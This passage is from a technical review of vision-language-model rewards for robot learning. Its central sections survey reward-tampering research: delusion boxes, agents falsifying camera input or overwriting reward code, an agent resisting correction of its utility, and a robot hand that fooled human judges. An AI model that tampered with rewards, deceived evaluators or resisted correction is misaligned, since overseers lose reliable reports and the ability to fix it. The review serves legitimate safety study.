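and training minimizes its average over the labeled pairs. Suppose the network gives 0.5 to a half-open drawer (x₁) and −0.3 to a closed one (x₀). Then P is 0.69. If the VLM chose the half-open drawer, the loss is 0.37, and training widens the gap between the scores a little. If the VLM chose the closed drawer, the loss is 1.17, and training pushes the scores together and may eventually reverse them. Only the gap matters, because adding the same number to both scores leaves P unchanged.

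This design also avoids most of the delay that a slow VLM would cause. On the robot-arm tasks, the VLM labels one pair for every 100 steps, while the small network supplies the reward for each step.

### What the tests measured

Wang and colleagues tested the method on seven simulated tasks. In three of them, a robot arm had to open a drawer, push a soccer ball into a goal or sweep a cube into a hole. The others were balancing a pole (CartPole), folding a cloth, straightening a rope and moving a glass of water without spilling it. The researchers ran training five times on each task, with a different random seed each time.

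RL-VLM-F did better than CLIP similarity on every task, and CLIP solved only the pole task. Wang and colleagues also trained a version, intended as an upper bound, with labels from the simulator's reward function instead of the VLM. RL-VLM-F did at least as well as this version on every task except cloth folding, and did better on sweeping. They suspect the sweeping result is due to the hand-written reward, which includes a term for grasping the cube even though the robot doesn't need to grasp it.

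CLIP may be a better source of rewards than these results suggest. *VLM-AR3L* repeated six of the seven tasks with a newer Gemini model as the labeler. RL-VLM-F succeeded every time on all six, but CLIP also succeeded every time at soccer and rope straightening. These success rates are inflated for both methods because they come from the best checkpoint of each run, with only five test episodes per checkpoint. On four Minecraft tasks, RL-VLM-F succeeded 29% to 53% of the time and did slightly worse than CLIP at fighting spiders.

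Wang and colleagues also asked the VLM to score each image from 0 to 1, and trained the reward network to predict the scores. Training on scores did worse than training on comparisons on all seven tasks. In the drawer task, the VLM probably gave most images a zero, so the network learned to always output zero. A comparison can still tell apart two images in which the drawer is nearly closed.

To measure how accurate the labels were, they sorted image pairs into ten groups by how much the two images differed in true progress. Accuracy generally rose with the difference. For similar images, the VLM was more likely to choose wrongly or report no difference, although correct labels outnumbered wrong ones on every task. One would expect the same pattern from a human judge, but it means the labels are least reliable for fine distinctions, such as whether a nearly closed drawer is closed.

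The simulated robot-arm tasks included aids that a physical robot would not have. Wang and colleagues made the arm transparent in the images for every method except RoboCLIP, so that the VLM could focus on the object. They also adjusted the camera and started the gripper close to the object. The policy learned from the simulator's exact state, and only the reward depended on images.

An invisible arm can't block the camera, so no policy here could have learned to hover between the camera and the object, as the robot hand did in OpenAI's 2017 experiments. The results on these three tasks are thus weak evidence about how RL-VLM-F would do with a visible arm. For physical robots, Wang and colleagues suggest editing the arm out of the images.

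Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) got less favorable results in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* when they retested RL-VLM-F with GPT-5.6 Luna as the labeler, again with a transparent arm and five seeds. The trained policies opened a drawer in 92% of test episodes but closed a door in only 39% and pressed a button in 28%. A baseline with access to the ground truth reached 86%, 100% and 88%. Each run used only 728 labeled pairs, compared with a limit of 20,000 on Wang and colleagues' robot-arm tasks, so longer training might have helped. On the other hand, Katkuri and colleagues had to try several tasks and camera positions to find ones that worked at all. They also had the VLM rank three, four or five images instead of two. None of these sizes was consistently better than pairs, but success varied so much between seeds that five runs were unlikely to reveal a modest difference.

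### Versions without new experience, and with human help

*Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback* (Venkataraman, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adapts RL-VLM-F to recorded data. The method draws all its image pairs from an existing dataset, trains the reward network once until it stops improving, and uses it to label the whole dataset. The policy then learns from the labeled data without collecting new experience. Trained on recordings of an arm moving at random, the policy opened a drawer 91% of the time, compared with 99% using the true reward and 0% using CLIP similarity. The researchers also used the method to teach a physical robot to pull a sleeve onto a manikin's arm.

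*Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) trains the policy directly on a vision-language model's preferences between recorded video segments, with no reward network. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) learns a preference function as RL-VLM-F does, but uses it for shaping, which adds extra reward to guide the agent toward the task's own reward.

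People can also label the pairs for which a model's judgment is uncertain. In *Preference VLM*, Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2025) first label each pair of video segments with LIV, an embedding model, by comparing the segments' total similarity to the goal sentence. The program keeps the label if it roughly agrees with the reward network's prediction and reverses it if the two disagree strongly. A person judges some of the cases in between. On five robot-arm tasks, this matched an established method that used twice as many human labels. Without human labels, the filtering didn't help, presumably because the reward network had learned from the same bad labels it was being used to detect.

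LIV's own weights stay frozen, but small layers on top of it train on the human labels and on the agent's experience. As part of that training, the layers learn to predict which action led from one image to the next. When Ghosh and colleagues removed this part, success rose at first and then fell. They attribute the fall to the policy reaching situations unlike those that people had labeled. Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, describe a later version in which a large VLM can take the person's place. They report needing 50% to 80% fewer of these more expensive labels.

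### A fixed model is not always a fixed reward

With a pure similarity reward, a given image gets the same reward throughout training, because CLIP, the goal sentence and the formula are fixed and the image is the only other input.

RL-VLM-F also keeps its VLM frozen, but the policy's reward comes from the small network, which changes with every batch of labels. The policy can't alter the VLM's answer about a given pair of images, but it has some influence over how the network changes, because the pairs come from its own experience.

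*VLM-AR3L* applied this kind of reward network to one expert demonstration after 512,000 training steps and again after 942,000, and the rewards for the same images were very different. Part of the difference may be harmless, because the Bradley-Terry loss lets the overall level of the scores drift. But *VLM-AR3L* attributes unstable learning on long tasks to these changes in reward, and adds a second network that compares each image with one from 16 steps earlier. This made the summed rewards along the demonstration more consistent between the two points in training.

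The table shows what stays fixed while the policy learns. "Training images" are the images used to train the reward model, not the images it scores. In every design that learns by acting, the scored images come from the policy's behavior.

| Design | Encoder or VLM | Prompt | Threshold | Reward network | Training images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP similarity (VLM-RM) | Fixed | Fixed | None | None | Fixed |
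| CLIP with a cutoff (Baumli and colleagues) | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | None | Fixed |
| RoboReward, Robometer | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed, if used to end episodes | None outside the model | Fixed |
| RL-VLM-F | Fixed | Fixed | None | Changes | New ones from the policy |
| RL-VLM-F on recorded data | Fixed | Fixed | None | Fixed before the policy learns | Fixed |
| LIV with human help | Encoder fixed, added layers change | Fixed | Changes | Changes | New ones from the policy |

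A reward network that keeps training on a VLM's preferences can correct some of its errors. If the policy finds an image that the network overrates, that image joins the pool from which the program draws pairs for the VLM to compare, and the VLM may judge it worse than others. But if the VLM also prefers the bad image, more labels will strengthen the error. CLIP similarity and RoboReward stay fixed during policy training, so an image that scores too high at the start will score just as high at the end.

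## Whether a fixed encoder prevents reward tampering

Freezing a model leaves its errors in place, but it might still protect against reward tampering, or wireheading, in which an agent interferes with the reward instead of earning it. Hibbard traces the term "wireheading" to a 1954 experiment in which rats pressed a bar that sent current into the reward center of their brains (*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, 2013).

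Research on reward tampering often recommends that the agent evaluate the future with its current reward function, which sounds a lot like freezing the encoder. Freezing gives some protection against changes to the reward function but none against changes to the images the encoder receives, so an agent that can falsify those images can raise its reward without altering the encoder.

### The delusion box

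*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes a "delusion box", a device between the world and an agent's sensors. The world produces an observation oₑ, the device applies a function d to it, and the agent receives o = d(oₑ). At first d changes nothing, but each of the agent's actions includes both an ordinary action in the world and a program for the device, so the agent can make d return anything. The delusion box represents any means by which an agent might control its own inputs.

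For their reinforcement learning agent, the reward is one of the numbers in the observation. The agent can therefore program the box to report 1, the highest possible reward, at every step. Whether this pays depends on how sure the agent is that the box exists. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, gives the comparison in this form. Let P(DB) be the probability that the agent assigns to the box's existence, and r the average reward it expects from honest work:

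value of using the box ≥ P(DB)

value of declining it ≤ r × P(DB) + (1 − P(DB))

The first line assigns zero reward to the case in which there is no box, and the second assumes that honest work receives the full reward of 1 in that case. Both assumptions favor declining the box. But with P(DB) = 0.8 and r = 0.6, using the box is still worth at least 0.8, and declining it is worth at most 0.48 + 0.20 = 0.68.

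Ring and Orseau also work out that the first value must exceed the second when P(DB) > 1/(2 − r). For an honest reward of 0.6, the threshold is about 0.71. For an agent that does its job very well, with r = 0.95, it is about 0.95. A higher threshold only delays the problem, since an agent that keeps exploring a world with a delusion box can become almost certain that the box is there. Hibbard notes that these arguments are not complete proofs, and Ring and Orseau themselves call them "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems.

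The one difference with a frozen encoder is that a fixed program computes the reward from the picture, whereas in this setup the reward arrives alongside the picture as a number. Ring and Orseau also analyze an agent whose reward is computed from its observations. A fixed function checks what their goal-seeking agent observes and gives a single reward when the observations show the goal achieved. The reward halves with every step of delay. If actually achieving the goal takes l steps and the box can produce observations that pass the check in k steps, the agent uses the box when P(DB) > 2^(k − l). With k = 3 and l = 10, the threshold is 1/128, less than 1%.

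Neither the checking function nor the rest of the agent's code ever changes in this argument, so the original case for the delusion box already assumes a frozen reward function. Ring and Orseau add in a footnote that a Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful, would be no safer. Of the four kinds of agent they considered, all would use the box constantly except the one that seeks out observations it cannot predict.

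### Utility computed from a model of the world

Hibbard's answer is to stop computing utility from observations. The agent first uses its history of actions and observations to infer a model of the world. It then computes utility from what the model implies about the world's state:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

Here h is the history, q is the learned model, z is one possible sequence of hidden states, and the sum runs over all such sequences. The utility of a history is the average utility of the situations that could have produced it, weighted by their probability.

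Suppose a robot has to open a drawer, and its model uses the history of its actions and observations to estimate a 20% probability that the drawer is now open. If an open drawer is worth 1 and a closed one 0, the robot's utility is 0.2. The robot could tape a photograph of an open drawer over its camera, but the history would include the taping as well as the new picture, so an accurate model would still give a probability of 20% and the utility would stay at 0.2. Hibbard stresses that the history has to include actions for this to work, but CLIP's input is only the picture.

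An agent can also lose reward by blinding its camera. In one of Hibbard's examples, the agent directly observes a variable that keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new random value. The agent earns a point whenever its last action matches the variable. If it watches, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, for an average of 0.875. If it writes its own observations instead, it has to guess, and the average falls to 0.5. When the world is perfectly predictable, though, an agent that has learned an accurate model no longer needs to look, so it no longer has this reason to leave its sensors alone.

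Hibbard demonstrates the approach with two small examples but does not prove that it works for agents in general. The approach also requires an accurate model, and designers must describe their goal in terms that match something in that model, which may contain nothing corresponding to "drawer". Hibbard's 2013 note illustrates the need for accuracy with someone who mistakes a pistol on the table for a hair dryer and tries to dry their hair with it, a serious failure that involves no wireheading.

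### When an agent would change its own goals

Instead of using the delusion box to alter what it observes, an agent might alter its own utility function, the formula that assigns values to outcomes. According to *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016), the ability to do this is harmless when the agent anticipates how a change to itself would affect its later behavior and evaluates that future with its current utility function.

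Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface with a bug. A certain command replaces the agent's utility function with one that always returns 1. Write hₖ for everything that has happened up to step k, and uₖ for the utility function in place at step k. Everitt and colleagues call an agent hedonistic if it maximizes

u₂(h₁) + γu₃(h₂) + γ²u₄(h₃) + …

and realistic if it maximizes

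u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + …

while taking into account how any change would affect its later play.

If γ is 0.95, a constant reward of 1 per step adds up to 20. Honest play that earns an average of 0.6 per step adds up to 12, and aimless play that earns 0.05 adds up to 1. The hedonistic agent enters the command because it expects 20 from doing so and 12 from playing chess. The realistic agent predicts that it would play aimlessly after entering the command, because the new function gives it no reason to win. By its current function, the command is therefore worth 1 and chess is worth 12. An agent that uses its current function but doesn't foresee the change in its play is indifferent between the two, and may enter the command by accident.

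If the realistic agent's designers made a mistake in u₁ and try to fix it, the agent has the same reason to resist the correction as it has to avoid the bug. The result also does not rule out the delusion box. Everitt and colleagues (2016) note in a footnote that the agent could still alter the chess program so that it reports wins. Yampolskiy was more pessimistic in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2013), concluding that wireheading remained an unsolved problem for self-improving optimizers above a certain level of capability.

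### Reward-function tampering and input tampering

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) distinguish reward-function tampering from input tampering in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. In reward-function tampering, the agent inappropriately influences the function that computes the reward. In input tampering, it leaves the function alone but falsifies the information that the function receives. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) still uses this distinction, and classes both a falsified report and a hidden observation as input tampering.

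Everitt and colleagues illustrate each problem with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds. In the version about the reward function, the reward is

R = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

and the two Θ values are themselves on the grid, where the agent can flip them between −1 and +1 by stepping on them. The reward starts out wrong and pays for rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects it. An ordinary reward-maximizing agent sets both values to +1 and collects everything.

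The main design principle against reward tampering is current-reward optimization, in which the agent evaluates all predicted future states with the reward function it has when it chooses. At step k, it maximizes the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ) over future steps t, instead of the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ). Flipping a tile then can't raise any plan's score. An agent that foresees how a new function would change its later behavior will still avoid the user and keep collecting rocks, but one that plans as if its present function will always govern its actions has no reason to avoid the user and ends up collecting diamonds. Another option is to have the agent learn the intended reward in a way that its own actions cannot bias.

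If Θ never changes, Θₜ and Θₖ are equal, and so are the two sums. Freezing would then give the agent the recommended objective without a special planning algorithm, which is the best theoretical argument for it.

In the input-tampering example, the agent can add fake diamonds to its own view. Everitt and colleagues compare them to little pictures taped to the camera lens, which follow the agent around. The most rewarding plan is to cover the whole view with fake diamonds and then go to the goal area. One remedy, suggested by Hibbard, is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world. Another is to base it on the full history of actions and observations, which includes the agent adding the fake diamonds. Belief-based reward works only if the reward function interprets the beliefs correctly. If it misinterprets some of them, the agent can seek out those beliefs instead.

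### A function of the state can still reward delusion

Basing utility on the world's state sounds like a complete answer to input tampering. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, show that it isn't. The state of the world includes the state of the agent's sensors. Let u′(s) be the reward that the agent deserves in state s, and dₛ whatever the sensors do to that number before the agent receives it. Then

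u(s) = dₛ(u′(s))

is a perfectly good function of the state, and it is highest when the sensors are stuck at the maximum. To avoid this, utility has to depend only on what Everitt and Hutter call the inner state, meaning everything except the delusion. For chess, that includes the positions of the pieces.

A frozen similarity reward has the same structure as their example:

r(s) = cos(f_I(camera(s)), f_T(l))

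The reward from a frozen encoder is a fixed function of the state s, which includes the camera and whatever is in front of it. But the reward is still highest for the image that best matches the prompt, however that image came about.

Everitt and Hutter also show that the incentive to falsify a sensor is weak if doing so barely changes utility. If a falsified sensor can change the utility of any state by at most ε, the expected utility of every action is within ε of what it would be without the falsification. An agent that can cover a camera's view with a photograph can probably move a similarity score across most of its usual range, so ε would be large in that case.

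Everitt and Hutter propose treating rewards as evidence about an unknown utility function and allowing only actions that would not bias that evidence. In a toy model with five situations and four sensor conditions, an ordinary agent always chose the condition in which the sensor reported the maximum reward. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only accurate sensors. The model covers a single action, though, and they present it as a tentative start. They also warn that designers may be unable to write a utility function over a neural network's internal representation, because the designers may not know which parts of the representation correspond to which parts of the world.

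Given these results, the argument for freezing has four premises: training does not change the reward function, the agent cannot change it by acting on the machine that runs it, the agent evaluates plans with this same function, and the function refers to the part of the world's state that matters for the task. If all four are true, the agent gains nothing by tampering.

### Training does not change the reward function

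Plain CLIP similarity and RoboReward keep the reward model's weights fixed during a run, which anyone can check by comparing the weights before and after. Reward networks that keep training on a VLM's preferences change during the run, even though the VLM itself is frozen.

When the reward function is in fact fixed, the agent can't bias its training, because that training has already finished. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) report in *AGI Safety Literature Review* that agents with a model of the world and a preprogrammed reward function are much less prone to hijack their reward. If the reward function is instead learned while the agent trains, the agent may influence the data toward a reward that is easier to earn.

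Freezing a reward function prevents useful corrections as well as harmful changes. In the grid with rocks and diamonds, an agent with its initial reward frozen would collect rocks forever without any tampering. The designs that Everitt and colleagues (2021) favor allow corrections while giving the agent no reason to manipulate them. Freezing therefore works well if the reward is accurate, but poorly for a model that gives its top score when the robot picks up the wrong object.

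A simulated run can confirm that the weights stayed the same during that run, but not what people do between runs. If engineers watch a policy, reword the prompt and train again, the policy's behavior has influenced the reward function through the engineers. Rewording the prompt usually improves the reward function, but it means the reward is not fixed over the whole project.

### The agent cannot reach the machine that computes the reward

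It is very safe to assume that the kneeling humanoid cannot tamper with its reward program. The program runs outside the simulated world, and no sequence of joint movements can edit it unless the simulator has a bug. Everitt and colleagues (2021) cite such bugs in versions of a Super Mario game, where particular sequences of moves execute arbitrary code. A capable agent could use this to set its own score.

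Freezing an encoder does little to prevent reward tampering, because it only stops the training program from updating the weights. File permissions, wiring and the computer's physical location determine whether anything else can overwrite the weights or replace the computed reward. The examples of self-modification in Everitt and colleagues (2016) include a robot that plugs itself into a terminal to patch its own code and a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer.

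Reward tampering is arguably not a practical concern for a robot arm learning to open drawers. The arm is extremely unlikely to stumble on a way to edit its reward, and engineers can run the reward model on a separate machine. Everitt and colleagues wrote in 2021 that agents mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering. They did not expect isolation or encryption to keep working indefinitely as agents improved, so they looked for designs that remove the incentive to tamper. Agents that operate computers are a harder case than robot arms because changing files may be part of their normal work.

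Simulator experiments are weak evidence about whether a fixed encoder prevents reward tampering. In most of them, no available action can alter the reward program, so a run without tampering reflects how the researchers built the experiment. They can learn about the agent only if they make tampering possible, as Everitt and colleagues do by putting the reward's settings on the grid. They call for more experiments like this. However, a tile on a small grid is much easier to find than a flaw in real software, so the frequency of tampering on the grid is weak evidence of its frequency on a robot.

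### The agent evaluates plans with this same function

This applies to a planner, an agent that predicts the results of its possible actions and picks the one with the best predicted result. Suppose a robot's planner considers overwriting its reward program so that it always returns 1. The planner predicts a future in which the robot lies on the floor, and it gives that future a low score because it uses the current reward function rather than the altered one.

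Many learning algorithms are model-free: they try actions, receive rewards and make the well-rewarded actions more likely, without predicting what the world will do. The humanoid learned to kneel this way. If a model-free learner somehow triggered the overwrite, the next reward would be 1, and the update would make the same action more likely. The original reward function would have no influence, because the algorithm uses only the rewards it receives.

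Everitt and colleagues (2018) point out that the self-modification results require an agent that has a model of the world and evaluates predicted futures with its current utility function, which model-free agents do not do. The agent must also foresee how a change to itself would affect its later actions. Q-learning, a common method, does not do this because it values each action as if the best possible actions will follow.

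Everitt and colleagues (2021) suggest that methods such as Q-learning may naturally ignore future changes to their reward function. An agent that ignores such changes has no reason to resist a correction, though whether this is good depends on who makes the change.

Model-free learners are plausibly still safer in practice, because a learner has to overwrite the reward program by chance before it can repeat the act, while a good planner might find the overwrite by searching. But that safety depends on how hard the reward program is to reach, because nothing in the learner's algorithm favors the frozen version once the learner has altered it.

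Ordinary robot simulations can't show whether a fixed encoder prevents reward tampering. They give agents no opportunity to overwrite anything, so they don't reveal the difference between a planner that would refuse to tamper and a learner that would repeat the tampering once it had happened.

Suppose a planner's world model predicts camera images and the planner scores them with frozen CLIP. A plan to hold up a photograph of a kneeling robot can get a high score before the robot has moved. The planner would still choose the delusion box, which alters its observations, even though it uses its current reward function and leaves that function unchanged.

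### The function refers to the state of the world

This is the weakest part of the argument. A frozen encoder scores pictures, and a goal such as an open drawer concerns the drawer.

The difference is harmless when the picture shows whether the agent has done the task in every situation the agent can bring about. Pole balancing filmed by a fixed side camera nearly meets this condition. The picture shows the pole's angle, and the agent can only move the cart, so it can't make a fallen pole look upright. Kneeling is less clear-cut, because the camera may not show whether the knees touch the floor.

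The reward also depends heavily on how the state is rendered as an image, as shown by the effect of colors and camera angle on the humanoid's kneeling. An agent that could alter its own camera or lighting could influence its reward in a similar way.

Defenders of image-based rewards rightly point out that every reward depends on some measurement, and a camera is just another instrument. The camera therefore needs protection as well as the encoder. They also argue that an agent relies on its camera and so has a reason to keep the view clear. Everitt and colleagues (2021) accept this when the agent and the reward function share the same observations. When the observations differ, the agent loses that reason and its net incentive to tamper is stronger. In RL-VLM-F's robot-arm tests, the policy received the simulator's exact state, so it would have lost no information by covering the camera.

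Scoring a whole video may help. RoboCLIP and RoboReward receive footage of the entire episode, which could include the moment when a robot lifts a photograph toward the lens. This is a limited form of the history-based reward that Everitt and colleagues describe. They argue that a suitable history-based function exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task. However, their example rewards only one exact sequence of moves, and they concede that such a function would be useless in practice. A pretrained video model would have to give the photograph trick a low score even though its training data may not include it. Another partial remedy is to render an image from the simulator's state instead of using the agent's camera, which is a step towards scoring the state itself.

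Simulated robots can rarely falsify their camera images. The virtual camera is usually placed where nothing can bump it, and there are no photographs or cards to put in front of it. The lack of input tampering in these experiments is therefore no evidence that a physical robot wouldn't tamper with its camera. Simulators are much better for finding ordinary misjudgments, because researchers can compare each image's score with the true state.

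### A photograph, a moved camera, a label and a robot hand

It is not always obvious whether an undeserved reward comes from tampering or from a reward function that misjudged an accurate image. Everitt and colleagues (2021) define input tampering as changing how the task-relevant features of the world relate to the observation, beyond the range the designers intended. A rough test is whether the image would have changed in the usual way if someone had opened or closed the drawer a moment earlier. If so, the relation is intact, and a wrong score is the reward function's mistake. An agent that seeks out such mistakes is exploiting the reward without tampering with it.

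A better encoder could fix a mistake that an attentive person would not make from the same picture. If the person would make it too, the reward function needs a different picture.

A robot that holds a photograph of an open drawer in front of the lens is tampering with the input, because opening the real drawer would no longer change the picture. An encoder that gives a high score has matched the picture correctly, and a person looking at the same picture would be wrong too. The camera still works normally and shows whatever is in front of it. Everitt and colleagues discuss this case, and it is why their definition refers to the features that matter for the task rather than to the world as a whole. If the photograph instead lies on a table beside the real drawer, a high score is a misjudgment, because the closed drawer is still in view and a person would notice it.

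Whether moving a camera counts as tampering depends on what the designers intended. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent which turns its head changes the relation between world and picture, but within an acceptable range. A camera on a robot's wrist is supposed to move, and so is a Minecraft player's view. When MineCLIP's early policies jerked the view around, they were using an ordinary control, and the poor rewards came from a model that had seen little video of that kind. But if a robot arm knocks a camera on a stand to an angle from which a closed drawer looks open, that is input tampering, even if the first knock was an accident. The definition doesn't include the agent's intent, and a model-free learner would repeat a rewarded accident as readily as a deliberate knock. An encoder's weights don't specify how far a camera may move, so the designers have to decide that and enforce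 it separately.

Suppose the robot places a card with the words "open drawer" next to the closed drawer, and the encoder's score rises. The robot has exploited an error in the encoder, though this feels like tampering because the card affects only the reward. The drawer is still in full view, and opening it would still change the picture. A person would read the card, see the closed drawer and give no reward. If the card were large enough to hide the drawer, it would be tampering for the same reason as the photograph. The two problems need different fixes, because protecting the camera would not help with the small card, and a better encoder would not help with a photograph that fills the frame.

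The hardest case to classify is OpenAI's robot hand from 2017, which only appeared to grasp an object. It was trained with the method from *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which learns from people's choices between clips. The hand's behavior could be called tampering because it blocked the view, so closing the fingers around the object would have changed the picture very little.

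This case is better described as a misjudgment. The hand did not interfere with the camera, and a hand in front of an object is a normal sight in any attempt at grasping. The camera view had shown depth poorly from the start, and the policy settled on a hand position where that mattered most. Unlike the card beside the drawer, this position misled people watching the clips, so a more careful judge of the same clips might have done no better.

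The reward in this case came from human choices, not a pretrained image model, so the case is not evidence about frozen encoders themselves. But it involved neither a change to the reward program nor a false picture, the two things the theory of tampering is meant to prevent. A frozen encoder with the same single view would have had no better information about depth than the people did.

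## Where the scores are wrong, and which errors a policy can reach

The robot hand earned its reward from a view that hid depth. Frozen encoders also misjudge images that show everything a person would need. Some of these mistakes are noise, irregular errors on ordinary images. Others are blind spots, where the encoder makes the same mistake about a class of images or sentences. Still others come from adversarial inputs, images that someone has constructed or selected to make the encoder err. Any of these errors can affect a reward, but a policy can exploit one only if its own actions can produce the image that triggers it.

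### Noise on ordinary images

Pictures of the same scene get very similar embeddings. In *CompoSET*, Delisle and Perona (2026) built 1,776 pairs of pictures that differ by one edit, such as a color, a count or a person's pose. The two pictures in a pair had an average CLIP similarity of 0.986, compared with 0.609 for two unrelated scenes. A robot's success and its near miss are a similar pair, so the difference in their rewards is likely to be small, and a shadow could easily change the score by as much.

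A frozen encoder always gives the same image the same score, so a robot that holds one pose for 100 steps receives the same scoring error 100 times, and the errors don't average out.

Before training agents, Huang and colleagues measured ordinary errors in three games: Crafter, a two-dimensional relative of Minecraft; Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari platform game; and Minigrid, a grid maze. They fine-tuned CLIP and a video model, X-CLIP, on expert play, using about 80,000 pairs of instructions and clips for Crafter and Minigrid and about 300 handmade pairs for Montezuma. They then set a cutoff score and counted how many of the held-out pairs above it were true matches. With CLIP, the share was about 98% in Crafter, 83% to 88% in Montezuma and 70% to 73% in Minigrid. With X-CLIP, it was 80% in Montezuma but about 20% in the other two games.

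Minigrid draws everything as simple colored shapes. Huang and colleagues blame this unfamiliar style for the many correct actions that went unrewarded. Fine-tuning on thousands of Minigrid clips evidently didn't remove the problem. The humanoid's colors had a similar effect on the kneeling reward.

### Word order and position

*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) tests whether a model can pick which of two captions matches a picture, such as "the horse is eating the grass" or "the grass is eating the horse". Guessing would be right half the time. CLIP was right 56% of the time for spatial relations, 61% for verbs, and 62% when the wrong caption swapped two objects' properties, so that a crouching cat beside an open door became an open cat beside a crouching door.

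Yuksekgonul and colleagues trace this to CLIP's training task, which is to match captions to pictures. Since a batch rarely contains two captions about the same things, a model can usually find the right one from its words, whatever their order. To test the idea, they shuffled the words in the captions of two standard datasets and had models match them to pictures. Most models did only slightly worse. The same happened when they cut each picture into nine pieces and rearranged them. The experiment shows that the training task does little to make a model learn word order, though it doesn't prove that this is how the weakness arose.

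Newer encoders still have the weakness. Each CompoSET test compares each of two pictures with each of their two captions. A model passes if both correct combinations score higher than both incorrect ones, which would happen 16.7% of the time by chance. Delisle and Perona tested 22 CLIP-type encoders, and all scored below chance. The best, a version of SigLIP 2, passed 13.9% of the time. The table gives the range of scores for 14 of the encoders.

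| What differs between the two pictures | Pass rate, percent |
| --- | --- |
| Color of one object | 20.4 to 52.4 |
| Action | 6.9 to 48.8 |
| Pose | 3.8 to 14.1 |
| Number of objects | 0.7 to 5.3 |
| State of an object | 0.2 to 3.2 |
| Whether an object is present | 0.0 to 2.9 |
| Position of an object | 0.0 to 0.7 |
| Colors exchanged between two objects | 0.3 to 18.6 |

Most robot tasks are about pose, state and position, so these results are a serious problem for similarity rewards, though not necessarily for every goal. A score below chance can come from a fixed bias, which harms some goals and helps others. Suppose a picture of an open drawer has a similarity of 0.30 with "an open drawer" and 0.29 with "a closed drawer", while a picture of a closed drawer has similarities of 0.27 and 0.28 with the same sentences. The open drawer scores higher for both sentences, so the pair fails the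 test. Plain similarity still works as a reward for opening the drawer, but when the goal is to close it, the robot gets a higher reward for leaving it open.

A similar error appears in What's Up, an older test of prepositions that Delisle and Perona reran. A small OpenAI CLIP gave the right picture the higher score 74.8% of the time when the caption contained "on", but only 36.9% of the time when it contained "under". A robot told to put a mug under a table would therefore usually get more reward for putting it on top. Delisle and Perona conclude from the low scores for exchanged colors that encoders systematically favor the wrong assignment, but a fixed preference for one picture or one caption would lower the scores just as much.

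Adding the opposite state as a negative prompt does not reliably correct the drawer reward. It could in principle, because negative prompts compare sentences for a single picture, and each picture in the example scores highest with its own caption. But when CompoSET tested this comparison separately, the best encoder was right for both pictures only 24.5% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. It scored 29.6% on the comparison that plain similarity relies on, which uses one sentence and two pictures.

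CompoSET's scenes are also harder than those in most simulated robot tasks. They contain about 21 objects on average, and an edit typically changes 8% of the pixels. A lone humanoid in front of a fixed camera is much easier, and CLIP's scores were good enough to teach it to kneel.

Training on harder captions has helped only a little. Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with shuffled captions as extra mismatches. The resulting model, NegCLIP, passed 7.0% of CompoSET's pairs, compared with 4.4% for OpenAI's model of the same size.

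Models that answer in words can do better. On 200 of the pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken, passed 42.5%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash passed only 12.0%. Gemini also favored the first picture it was shown. When asked which of two pictures fit a caption, it was right 76.5% of the time if the correct picture came first and 30.0% if it came second. Delisle and Perona corrected for this by asking each question in both orders. A reward system that asks a VLM to compare two images, as RL-VLM-F does, needs the same precaution.

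### Negation

In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) had models choose the correct description of a photo from four options. On one set of photos, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct description said what the photo included, and 3% of the time when it said what the photo didn't include. Alhamoud and colleagues found that the embeddings of phrases like "a dog" and "no dog" are nearly indistinguishable, and suggest that training links objects strongly to their names but gives little weight to words like "no".

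*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) qualifies this. Adding "not" to a phrase changed its embedding by 31% of the embedding's length, in a fairly consistent direction across concepts. But the embeddings of photos with and without the named object barely differed along that direction. The text encoder therefore represents the word, but this barely helps cosine similarity distinguish the two kinds of photo.

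Negation also affects models that answer in words. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *NegVQA*, tested 20 of them on 7,379 two-choice questions with negation, and the models were substantially less accurate than on the original questions.

Designers can avoid much of this by rewording. MineCLIP's negative prompts, such as "hunt a sheep", name the unwanted act directly, and the formula does the subtraction. A prompt such as "carry the glass without spilling" is riskier because a picture of spilled water may match it quite well.

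### Altered recordings that still scored highly

Huang and colleagues name two kinds of error they expected in their games. In state entanglement, behavior scores highly because it resembles the words of the instruction, even though it leaves the world in the wrong state, as when an agent takes the blue pill instead of the red one. In composition insensitivity, an agent may score highly despite skipping a step or doing the steps in the wrong order. For example, an agent told to "tidy the room before leaving" may still get a high score if it leaves without tidying, or tidies only after it has left and come back.

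To look for these errors, they took recordings that matched their instructions and altered one or the other:

- They played the frames backward, so that the agent appeared to undo what it had done.
- They negated the instruction, turning "do" into "do not do" or "avoid".
- They joined two recordings and their two instructions, then swapped the order of the recordings or of the instructions.
- They joined two pairs in the same way and removed one recording or one instruction, so that the two sides no longer matched in full.

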